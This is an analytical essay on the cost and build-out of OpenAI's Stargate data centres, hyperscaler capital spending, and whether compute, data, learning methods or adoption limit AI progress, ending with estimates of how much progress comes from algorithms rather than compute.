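Work at Abilene began in mid-2024, more than six months before the announcement. The construction company Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The first building was running by late September 2025. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured.

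The third and fourth buildings took longer. Their permits gave a completion date of March 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they were running by 23 May, but Cleanview, citing Crusoe, reported that they were still not online in June. They may have been only partly equipped, which would explain the conflicting accounts. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, so it delivered about 69,000 between March and May. Each building holds 50,000. If the first two were already full, Oracle had supplied only about two thirds of the chips for the third and fourth by the end of May.

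On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI assumes the last two took as long as an earlier building and counts them as running from 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. But EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that on 20 November Oracle still described construction there as close to completion, so the safer figure for autumn 2026 is six buildings and 764,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's October estimate for Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Power and cooling faults also took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter.

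For anyone reading the announcements, the gap between the capacity OpenAI had secured and the capacity it could use matters more than a delay of some months, which is not unusual for a building project of this size. On 22 April 2026 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of buildings running there from four to two, as its *Changelog* records. A week after Oracle's post, OpenAI announced that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts, about fifty times what was operational at Abilene. Even with all eight buildings running, Abilene would supply only 8% of the target, or 12% if the target counts power for whole sites.

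Only part of the money can be traced. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's six delivered buildings and their chips cost $23.4 billion, and that all eight will cost $31.2 billion. Money has also gone into unfinished sites. Crusoe borrowed $2.3 billion and later $7.1 billion for construction, according to Palladium. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, the SoftBank company that is building the Milam County site. In November Oracle said it had enough funding to fulfil its OpenAI contract. Nearly halfway through the plan's four years, the finished part of Stargate accounts for less than a quarter of the $100 billion that the partners were going to start deploying immediately, and less than 5% of the $500 billion total.

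### What $500 billion buys

New Carlisle's estimated cost in March 2026 was about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, $500 billion would pay for 14.5 such sites, with a total of 13 gigawatts of computing power and 9.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's October estimate was $39.3 billion for the site, which had grown by then. At that estimate's cost per H100-equivalent, $500 billion would pay for 10.4 million H100-equivalents.

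The answer depends heavily on the chip generation. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, Abilene runs on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* assumes chips later than Blackwell.

| Site used for the price | Cost | H100-equivalents | Cost of each | Bought by $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | $34.5 billion | 686,000 | $50,300 | 9.9 million |
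| Abilene, all eight buildings | $31.2 billion | 1,019,000 | $30,600 | 16.3 million |
| Shackelford, when finished | $53.0 billion | 3,623,000 | $14,600 | 34.2 million |

All three sites cost an estimated $38 billion or so per gigawatt of computing power, because Epoch AI applies the same rate to each. The difference comes entirely from how much calculation the chips do per watt. If Nvidia charges more for its faster chips, as one would expect, $500 billion would buy fewer than 34 million.

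The plan implies a higher price, $50 billion per gigawatt. Private power plants may explain part of the gap. Crusoe's head, Chase Lochmiller, has said that its datacentres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not chips. Epoch AI allows $12 billion for construction and land. Adding Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networks to Crusoe's figure gives about $45 billion.

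Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes three months to install, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. These totals are rough, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At New Carlisle's price, $500 billion would have bought the equivalent of half the AI computing power sold by then, or about 60% of what was operating. At Abilene's price, it would have bought as much as was operating.

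The capacity this money buys will be a much smaller share of the total by the time it is all spent. If the number of operating H100-equivalents keeps growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it will rise from 16 million to about 42 million by the end of 2026, and 10 million would be only a quarter of that.

Half a trillion dollars of hardware would also cut the reducible error in pretraining by only a little more than half, unless the method improved too. If OpenAI could join 9.9 million H100-equivalents into a single machine and train a model on it for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the run would use 3.4×10^28 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as Grok 4's. By the corrected 2024 scaling formula, the reducible error would fall to 47% of its value at Grok 4's scale. With the 34 million H100-equivalents implied by Shackelford's projected price, it would fall to 38%. These figures cover only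 one run, and the hardware would be free for other work after the 100 days.

### Pledges, contracts and actual spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together exceeded Stargate's headline figure in under nine months. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent more than $515 billion on capital expenditure between January and September 2026. Over $210 billion of that came in the third quarter, up 84% from about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. In all of 2024 they spent about $250 billion.

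| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
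| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Stargate's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, and the four companies plan to spend nearly six times that in 2026. Together with Oracle, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Not all of this spending goes to AI, and the companies do not report an exact share. Amazon's total includes its retail business. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending, or 65% (Fitzgerald prints 73%, which doesn't match his own figures). If we count only AWS's share of Amazon's spending and everything the other three companies spent, about 87% of the quarter's total went to cloud and AI infrastructure. This figure is close to an upper limit for AI, since AWS also buys equipment for ordinary cloud computing.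 Google says the vast majority of its spending is on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. Of that infrastructure spending, 65% goes to servers and networks and 35% to datacentres.

Adding these figures to the pledges in the news would count much of the money more than once. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI promises to pay Oracle for computing over many years. That promise is part of both OpenAI's forecast of its cloud spending, which the Wall Street Journal put at $750 billion in July 2026, and Oracle's $664 billion backlog of signed contracts. Oracle's chip purchases for the site then count as capital expenditure, and the site counts towards Stargate's $500 billion. Likewise, 2 of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI says it has secured come from Amazon, whose spending on them belongs in Amazon's own figures.

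Capital expenditure, counted only for the company that owns the asset, is a better measure of the building under way than the sum of Stargate, OpenAI's forecast, Oracle's backlog, Google's $924 billion of future purchase commitments and the four companies' 2026 spending, which is more than $3.5 trillion. Customers may still have supplied some of the cash for that capital expenditure. Oracle's was $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, but customers had prepaid for $10.5 billion of it.

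A company's capital expenditure can also leave out much of the cost of datacentres it leases. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease when they open. Other owners are paying the rest. Guarantees don't belong in a total of datacentre spending. Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the Ohio lease and nobody else wants the site, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Nvidia will pay nothing if the project succeeds.

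Announced costs may also cover different things. OpenAI puts the 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia at just over $30 billion, or less than $10 billion per gigawatt. That is about the price of buildings with power but no chips, which Cleanview puts at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's usual rate, which includes chips, the Georgia site would cost over $100 billion.

### From sold-out capacity to better models

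When a datacentre is sold out, customers want more computing at the current price than the owner can supply. But they may want it only to run existing models, which doesn't directly improve the best ones. Altman attributed OpenAI's shortage to the company's growth, and Pichai was asking how to meet demand. None of the executives described a training run that was delayed by a lack of datacentre capacity.

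OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's supply, so it did not limit the largest training runs in 2025 either. A developer with enough money could have outbid other users for more, though at a rising price.

OpenAI trained both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, which is some evidence that datacentre capacity is the bottleneck. But only two buildings, with about 255,000 H100-equivalents, were running when OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 there. Running all of those chips for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would give 8.7×10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's best model at the time therefore came from a site with about 2% of the power the company had under contract. More capacity might have made GPT-5.5 better, but OpenAI was able to train it without the rest.

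Comparing companies weakens the inference further. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Yet in 2026 competition from Anthropic was strong enough that Denise Dresser, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote to staff about it. She argued that OpenAI's early purchases of compute gave it "a real structural advantage". If capacity alone set capability, Anthropic should not have been so close. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies may divide their compute differently between training and serving customers, and any advantage from capacity contracted for 2028 would not show up in models yet.

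OpenAI also turned down capacity in March 2026, when it dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Palladium attributes this to a revised forecast of what OpenAI needed, while Epoch AI says that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjoining 900-megawatt site, which supports the claim of an industry-wide shortage, but OpenAI evidently didn't think all available capacity was worth taking regardless of price, location and timing.

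The loop that OpenAI describes better explains how a shortage of datacentre capacity could limit AI capability. If a developer turns customers away, it loses revenue that it could have spent on research and larger training runs. It may also have to take chips from its researchers to keep its products running. A shortage of datacentres can therefore slow progress even if it doesn't directly delay any training run. The size of the effect depends on how developers divide their chips between products and research, whether customers keep paying, and whether researchers can turn extra compute into better models.

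## The cases that data, ideas or adoption are scarcer

AI models score very well on hard tests but have changed the economy much less than their scores would suggest. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called this "one of the very confusing things" about the models in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Critics of the view that more compute alone would close this gap think something else is scarcer: records of how people do their jobs, a better method of learning, or organisations that can put AI to use.

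### Data: the jobs nobody wrote down

In December 2024 Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from. The AI researcher Will Depue extends this argument to automation in *A Stargate for Data* (2026). He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning are already good enough to automate most economically valuable work, given more compute and a little progress in methods. Compute has grown smoothly because investors have paid for it, but nobody has made similar progress in recording the knowledge models would need. He describes the internet as a one-time subsidy that people built up over decades without meaning to, and says models nearly always do worst where the web covers a subject thinly.

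Depue estimates that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, but his argument depends more on what the text covers than on how much of it there is. If an insurer's staff know how to settle disputed claims but nobody has written the procedure down, a model can't learn it from another trillion tokens of web text, and a more efficient learning method wouldn't help. He also thinks obscure data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that improves a model by 1% can justify a very high price if it lets the model do all of a job instead of 99% of it.

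Depue's main evidence is a comparison between occupations. He is sure that the best models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good training data for them. That may be true, but programming also has the advantage that a computer can run a program and check whether it works, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. A law firm's archive would provide examples of good work but no reliable way to mark new attempts. Depue counts tasks with a marking scheme as data, so this point fits his argument, but it means that part of the shortage he describes is a shortage of ways to judge answers.

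Amodei told Patel that training doesn't need to cover every skill, because he expects broad training to generalise. He remembered giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. A model can also read an employer's records when it starts work. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large body of code, but a model can take the code into its context, the text it can consider at one time. Amodei reckoned that a million tokens of context could hold what a person learns in days or weeks.

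Patel objected that programming is unusual, because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. For jobs without such a record, Amodei expects the model to gather the information itself. To edit Patel's podcast, it would study old episodes and the history of edits, read what people say online, and question Patel and his staff. It would have to use a computer very reliably to do this. Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

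This answer works well for knowledge that is in files or that somebody can explain, but less well for skills that people can't put into words and records that companies refuse to share. A commenter on Depue's essay argued that companies would be foolish to sell the data behind their competitive edge to AI developers, and suggested instead a model that learns inside the customer's own systems and passes nothing back. Current models can do this only within the limits of their context, so the proposal would need a new method of learning.

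### Ideas: the argument from sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. Sutskever, Sutton and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, all think that people are far better at this than current models. Their arguments differ in detail, but together they come to roughly this:

1. Models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing.
2. Evolution doesn't fully explain the difference, because people also learn quickly in fields too recent to have shaped the brain.
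3. People must therefore have a better method of learning, and a machine could have it too.
4. More compute and data will not turn the present method into that one.
5. Much valuable work requires learning things on the job that no developer could have put into the training data.

Language models train on far more words than a person encounters. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would take in about 660 million words in 20 years. A training run on 30 trillion words uses about 45,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model learns far more subjects than any person, and people also learn through sight and touch. Sutskever responds that a 15-year-old knows much less but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

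LeCun's usual example is driving. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that nobody has built a fully autonomous car, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world.

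Sutskever agrees with LeCun's conclusion but thinks evolution may explain much of the driving example. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have inherited much that helps us do both. He therefore uses mathematics and programming as his examples, since our ancestors needed neither. He infers that if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they must simply be better at learning.

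Sutskever's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a new skill can use old abilities. Mathematics, for example, may draw on inherited capacities for language, space and quantity. He also concedes that neurons may do more computing than we think, in which case some of the brain's advantage would come from compute. He says he has views on the missing principle but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

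Amodei replies that pretraining corresponds partly to evolution and partly to a lifetime's learning. If so, it would be wrong to compare a model's entire training with one person's childhood. He similarly places learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. But this doesn't explain why people learn mathematics and programming so efficiently.

His argument that the inefficiency may not matter is stronger. A model keeps what it has learned, and its developer can copy it, whereas every child has to start again. If 100 million people use a model trained on 30 trillion words, that is 300,000 words per user, about the length of three novels. Sutton himself thinks that copying what one machine has learned into the next would save a huge amount of effort.

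Sutton's case is strongest on what a model has to learn after its release, where copying doesn't help. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he and Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, set out the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. Whatever a model learns in advance is therefore a crude approximation, and the model has to keep adjusting to its own part of the world. But a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Sutton also calls training on artificially generated data "a big mistake", because any program that generates it represents a much smaller world than the real one.

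Simply updating a model's parameters after every conversation doesn't work, because training on one new example can destroy much of what the model had learned. Javed says the coding tool Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before each update, but then no user can teach their own copy something specific. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning speed, so that most barely change with a new example, and regularly adding fresh, random units to the network so that it doesn't lose the ability to learn. He calls the forgetting problem "totally curable". But Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and that results would get worse before they got better. Amodei thinks developers have a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two, and that AI can become enormously valuable even if they don't.

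### How far scale can stand in for ideas

More compute does improve sample efficiency somewhat. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given error. Under the corrected 2024 scaling formula, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla could match its error with about 390 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, using 2.8 times the compute. But even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens, more than 200 times what the imagined person takes in over 20 years. The formula describes only the present method, so this supports the critics' claim that size alone won't make models learn as efficiently as people.

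In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. Hooker attributes the trend to techniques that need little extra training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and good answers, learning from a stronger model's output, reasoning step by step and looking up documents.

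However, Falcon 180B had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times the training compute, because Llama was trained on four times as much data. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, that is about 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8×10^24 for Falcon. Beating a model that used five times the compute is still a substantial gain, but a much smaller one than the parameter counts suggest. A small model trained on a stronger model's output also benefits from the compute that went into the stronger model.

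Hooker also objects that scaling laws don't reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which few defenders of scaling would deny. The laws' predictions of model error have problems too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

Sutskever predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks AI is now returning to an age of research, with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". The dates are loose, since he had earlier told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes the Reuters remark, called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

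Sutskever supports the prediction with two examples. Researchers built AlexNet, the image recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, on two GPUs. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates with about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only because it kept working when people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A shortage of compute can therefore delay recognition of a good idea even if it doesn't prevent someone from having it. Sutskever also stands to benefit from the view that the largest computers aren't necessary, because he has raised $3 billion for a company with much less compute than its rivals.

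### How the critics' predictions have fared

The mathematical results of 2026, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's agents found in September, count against some of the critics' claims. Developers have now got PhD-level expertise out of AI, at least in mathematics, though Sutton mocked the idea that anyone could get it out of "something that doesn't learn at all anymore".

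But Sutton and LeCun had reasons for treating mathematics as a special case. Sutton told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), that finding a proof is more like standard planning than like learning about the physical world. A mathematician, like a chess player, knows exactly which moves the rules allow, while a robot has to discover what its actions will do. LeCun said in Seoul that language models excel at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences. The mathematical results show that models can make major discoveries without learning as efficiently as people, which weakens the argument that poor sample efficiency limits what AI can do. They don't refute either man's claims about the physical world.

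Nobody appears to have tested Sutskever's prediction. Even a 100-day training run on $500 billion of hardware, bought at New Carlisle's price, would use less than 100 times Grok 4's training compute. If the progress since his interview already amounts to a transformation, better methods presumably contributed, because scale has grown by much less than a hundredfold.

The critics get more support from research where there is no known answer to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the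 agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a bigger budget would hardly have helped. The sample was only two papers, however, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Better software for directing the agents might also have changed the result.

Some former sceptics have changed their minds. In an essay excerpted in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), the AI researcher Samuel Albanie describes colleagues who publicly doubted AI in 2023 and 2024 and quietly began to use it in 2025. He says engineers come to believe in the importance of compute when the results of scaling shock them in a field they know well. His account is evidence that the models became useful, but it doesn't show that compute was the reason.

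### Adoption: a limit on effects

The last rival view concerns how models are adopted once they exist. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies.

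Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Suppose a drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials. If AI made discovery a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over six years. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes that part. If p is 0.4, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1.67 times, however good the AI becomes. Kapoor and colleagues want research into how to make drug trials faster too.

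This view is compatible with the claim that compute limits AI. Compute could determine how good the best model is, while hospitals, regulators and employers determine how soon people benefit from it. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree with people who think a sufficiently capable AI would remove all obstacles to adoption.

Amodei mostly agrees about the obstacles to adoption, though he expects it to be much faster than for earlier technologies. He says large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan how thousands of programmers will use it. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, people would still have to make the drugs, get them approved and distribute them. The world has had a polio vaccine for more than 50 years and still hasn't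 eradicated the disease.

Patel is less convinced that slow adoption is the constraint. In some ways an AI should be easier to take on than a person, since it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has proved reliable. Yet employers routinely go through the trouble of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages. He suspects that people often blame slow adoption for things that models simply can't do. One test would be to follow companies that already have access to the same model. The slower ones should catch up as they reorganise if organisational obstacles are holding them back, but they will have to wait for a better model if this one lacks something they need.

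Slow adoption can also limit capability, because it leaves developers with less revenue to spend on compute for later models. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, but the company has to order datacentre capacity a year or two in advance. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less than his technical forecast alone would justify.

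Several questions of fact divide these views:

- How much of AI's improvement has come from more compute, and how much from better methods? Hooker's case depends on methods having contributed a lot.
- Is useful training data running out, or can developers buy, record or generate enough of it? Depue expects a shortage in most occupations unless they make an effort comparable to Stargate.
- What is holding up new datacentres, and how quickly can builders overcome it?
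- How do developers divide their compute between building models and running them?
- Will customers pay enough, and soon enough, to fund the next round of datacentres?
- Can researchers, or AI systems that do research, find better methods without much more compute? Sutskever thinks that a company with $3 billion can, while Patel doubts that anyone can recognise the next transformer without testing it at scale.

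## How much progress has come from compute and how much from better methods

Up to 2023, growing compute probably did more than better methods to improve pretraining. The best models have since improved a great deal while their final training runs grew fairly little, which suggests that methods now contribute more. The split is hard to measure, partly because some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

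### Fitting a trend to the calendar

If a new model matches last year's with a third of the compute, methods have become three times as efficient in a year. Such clean comparisons are rare, because developers usually change their methods and their compute together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate statistically instead. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted the 2022 scaling law with an added term for the year:

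L = (A/N^a) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

L is again the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which the two terms shrink when N and D stay the same. Ho and colleagues left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it well from their data.

In this formula, a year of better methods lowers the error as much as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(g/a) and the number of training tokens, D, by e^(h/b). Compute is roughly 6ND, so the product of those two factors is the yearly gain in compute efficiency. A model's effective compute is the amount that the reference year's methods would have needed for the same result, which is its actual compute multiplied by all the yearly gains since then.

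Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 15-fold a year. Under the corrected 2024 scaling formula, halving a model's error above the irreducible minimum takes 49 times as much compute.

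| Source of growth | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of the growth | Years to halve the error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 5× | 59% | 2.4 |
| Methods alone | 3× | 41% | 3.5 |
| Both together | 15× | 100% | 1.4 |

Gains from compute and methods multiply, so their shares of progress are calculated with logarithms. If compute contributes a fivefold gain each year and better methods a threefold gain, the total is fifteenfold, and compute's share is log 5 / log 15, or about 59%. The split is sensitive to the estimate for methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, which would put the share of methods between 30% and 53% if the gain from compute stayed at fivefold.

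Ho and colleagues' totals give a similar split, with compute accounting for 58% of progress between 2014 and 2023 on a logarithmic scale. Their trend implies that better methods helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Comparing particular models gave compute a larger share. Larger models and datasets accounted for 93% of the predicted improvement from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-3.

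This approach credits better methods with all progress that the amount of compute and data doesn't explain, including gains from higher-quality data. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

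### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for these gains by training small transformers. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the method for encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to 76 times, far short of 22,000.

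Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to bring its error within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times less to bring it within 2.5. They then extended the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to the ratio of parameters to tokens accounted for 88% of that gain.

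The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in either slope would change it a lot. The older data can't resolve the question either, because versions of Ho and colleagues' formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, progress can't be divided cleanly into 59% from compute and 41% from methods. If a method's advantage over its predecessor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year even when nobody invents a new method. Under Ho's formula, all of that rise would count as progress in methods, but it would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. In the example above, a 1.6-fold scale effect would mean that new methods contributed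 only about 1.85-fold of the threefold yearly gain, and 77% of the growth in effective compute would depend on adding compute.

Estimates of progress from better methods depend just as much on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more and more compute, for which two different rates of progress are both correct. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. But it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain over them is zero.

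*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates capability to the logarithm of compute with a straight line. A better method can shift the whole line, which saves every developer the same proportion of compute, or make it steeper, which saves a larger proportion for developers who have more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. A company without enough compute could then keep inventing methods, but its models wouldn't improve until it got more chips.

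The transformer and the extra compute produced more progress together than the sum of what each would have produced alone, so compute can't take all the credit for the transformer's gains, and any percentage split of past progress between compute and methods is partly a matter of convention. A better-defined question is how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Judging by these experiments, the answer is less than Ho's trend suggests.

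### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Reaching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. Yet the paper attributes 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The best model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end, and by the paper's figures GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

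That multiple looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4×10^23 FLOP. Five thousand times that is 4×10^27, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, but in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI expects that it used slightly less training compute than Grok 4. The multiple would then be about 600 at most. Even so, compute would account for about three quarters of the combined gain from compute and shared methods.

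Better methods did much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied widely between developers, and differed 41-fold between the more and less efficient models of the same developer.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data matched the oldest data's benchmark results with 12 times less compute, while the newest recipe matched the oldest recipe's results with 3.7 times less.

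Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold in six years. If the compute savings were independent, they would have multiplied to 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found similar overlap, so adding up the published savings of separate innovations probably overstates progress.

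Both experiments used small models, where better data may help most. Patel and Han think that large models need less careful filtering, and that better training recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within hardware limits. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, also objects to calling everything except compute "algorithmic progress". Ho finds this objection persuasive when he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though their designs are not very different.

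The last column of the table shows what share of progress would belong to compute if compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 62% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5× | 56% |
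| Patel and Han | small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 78% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | all training, early 2026 | 10× | 41% |

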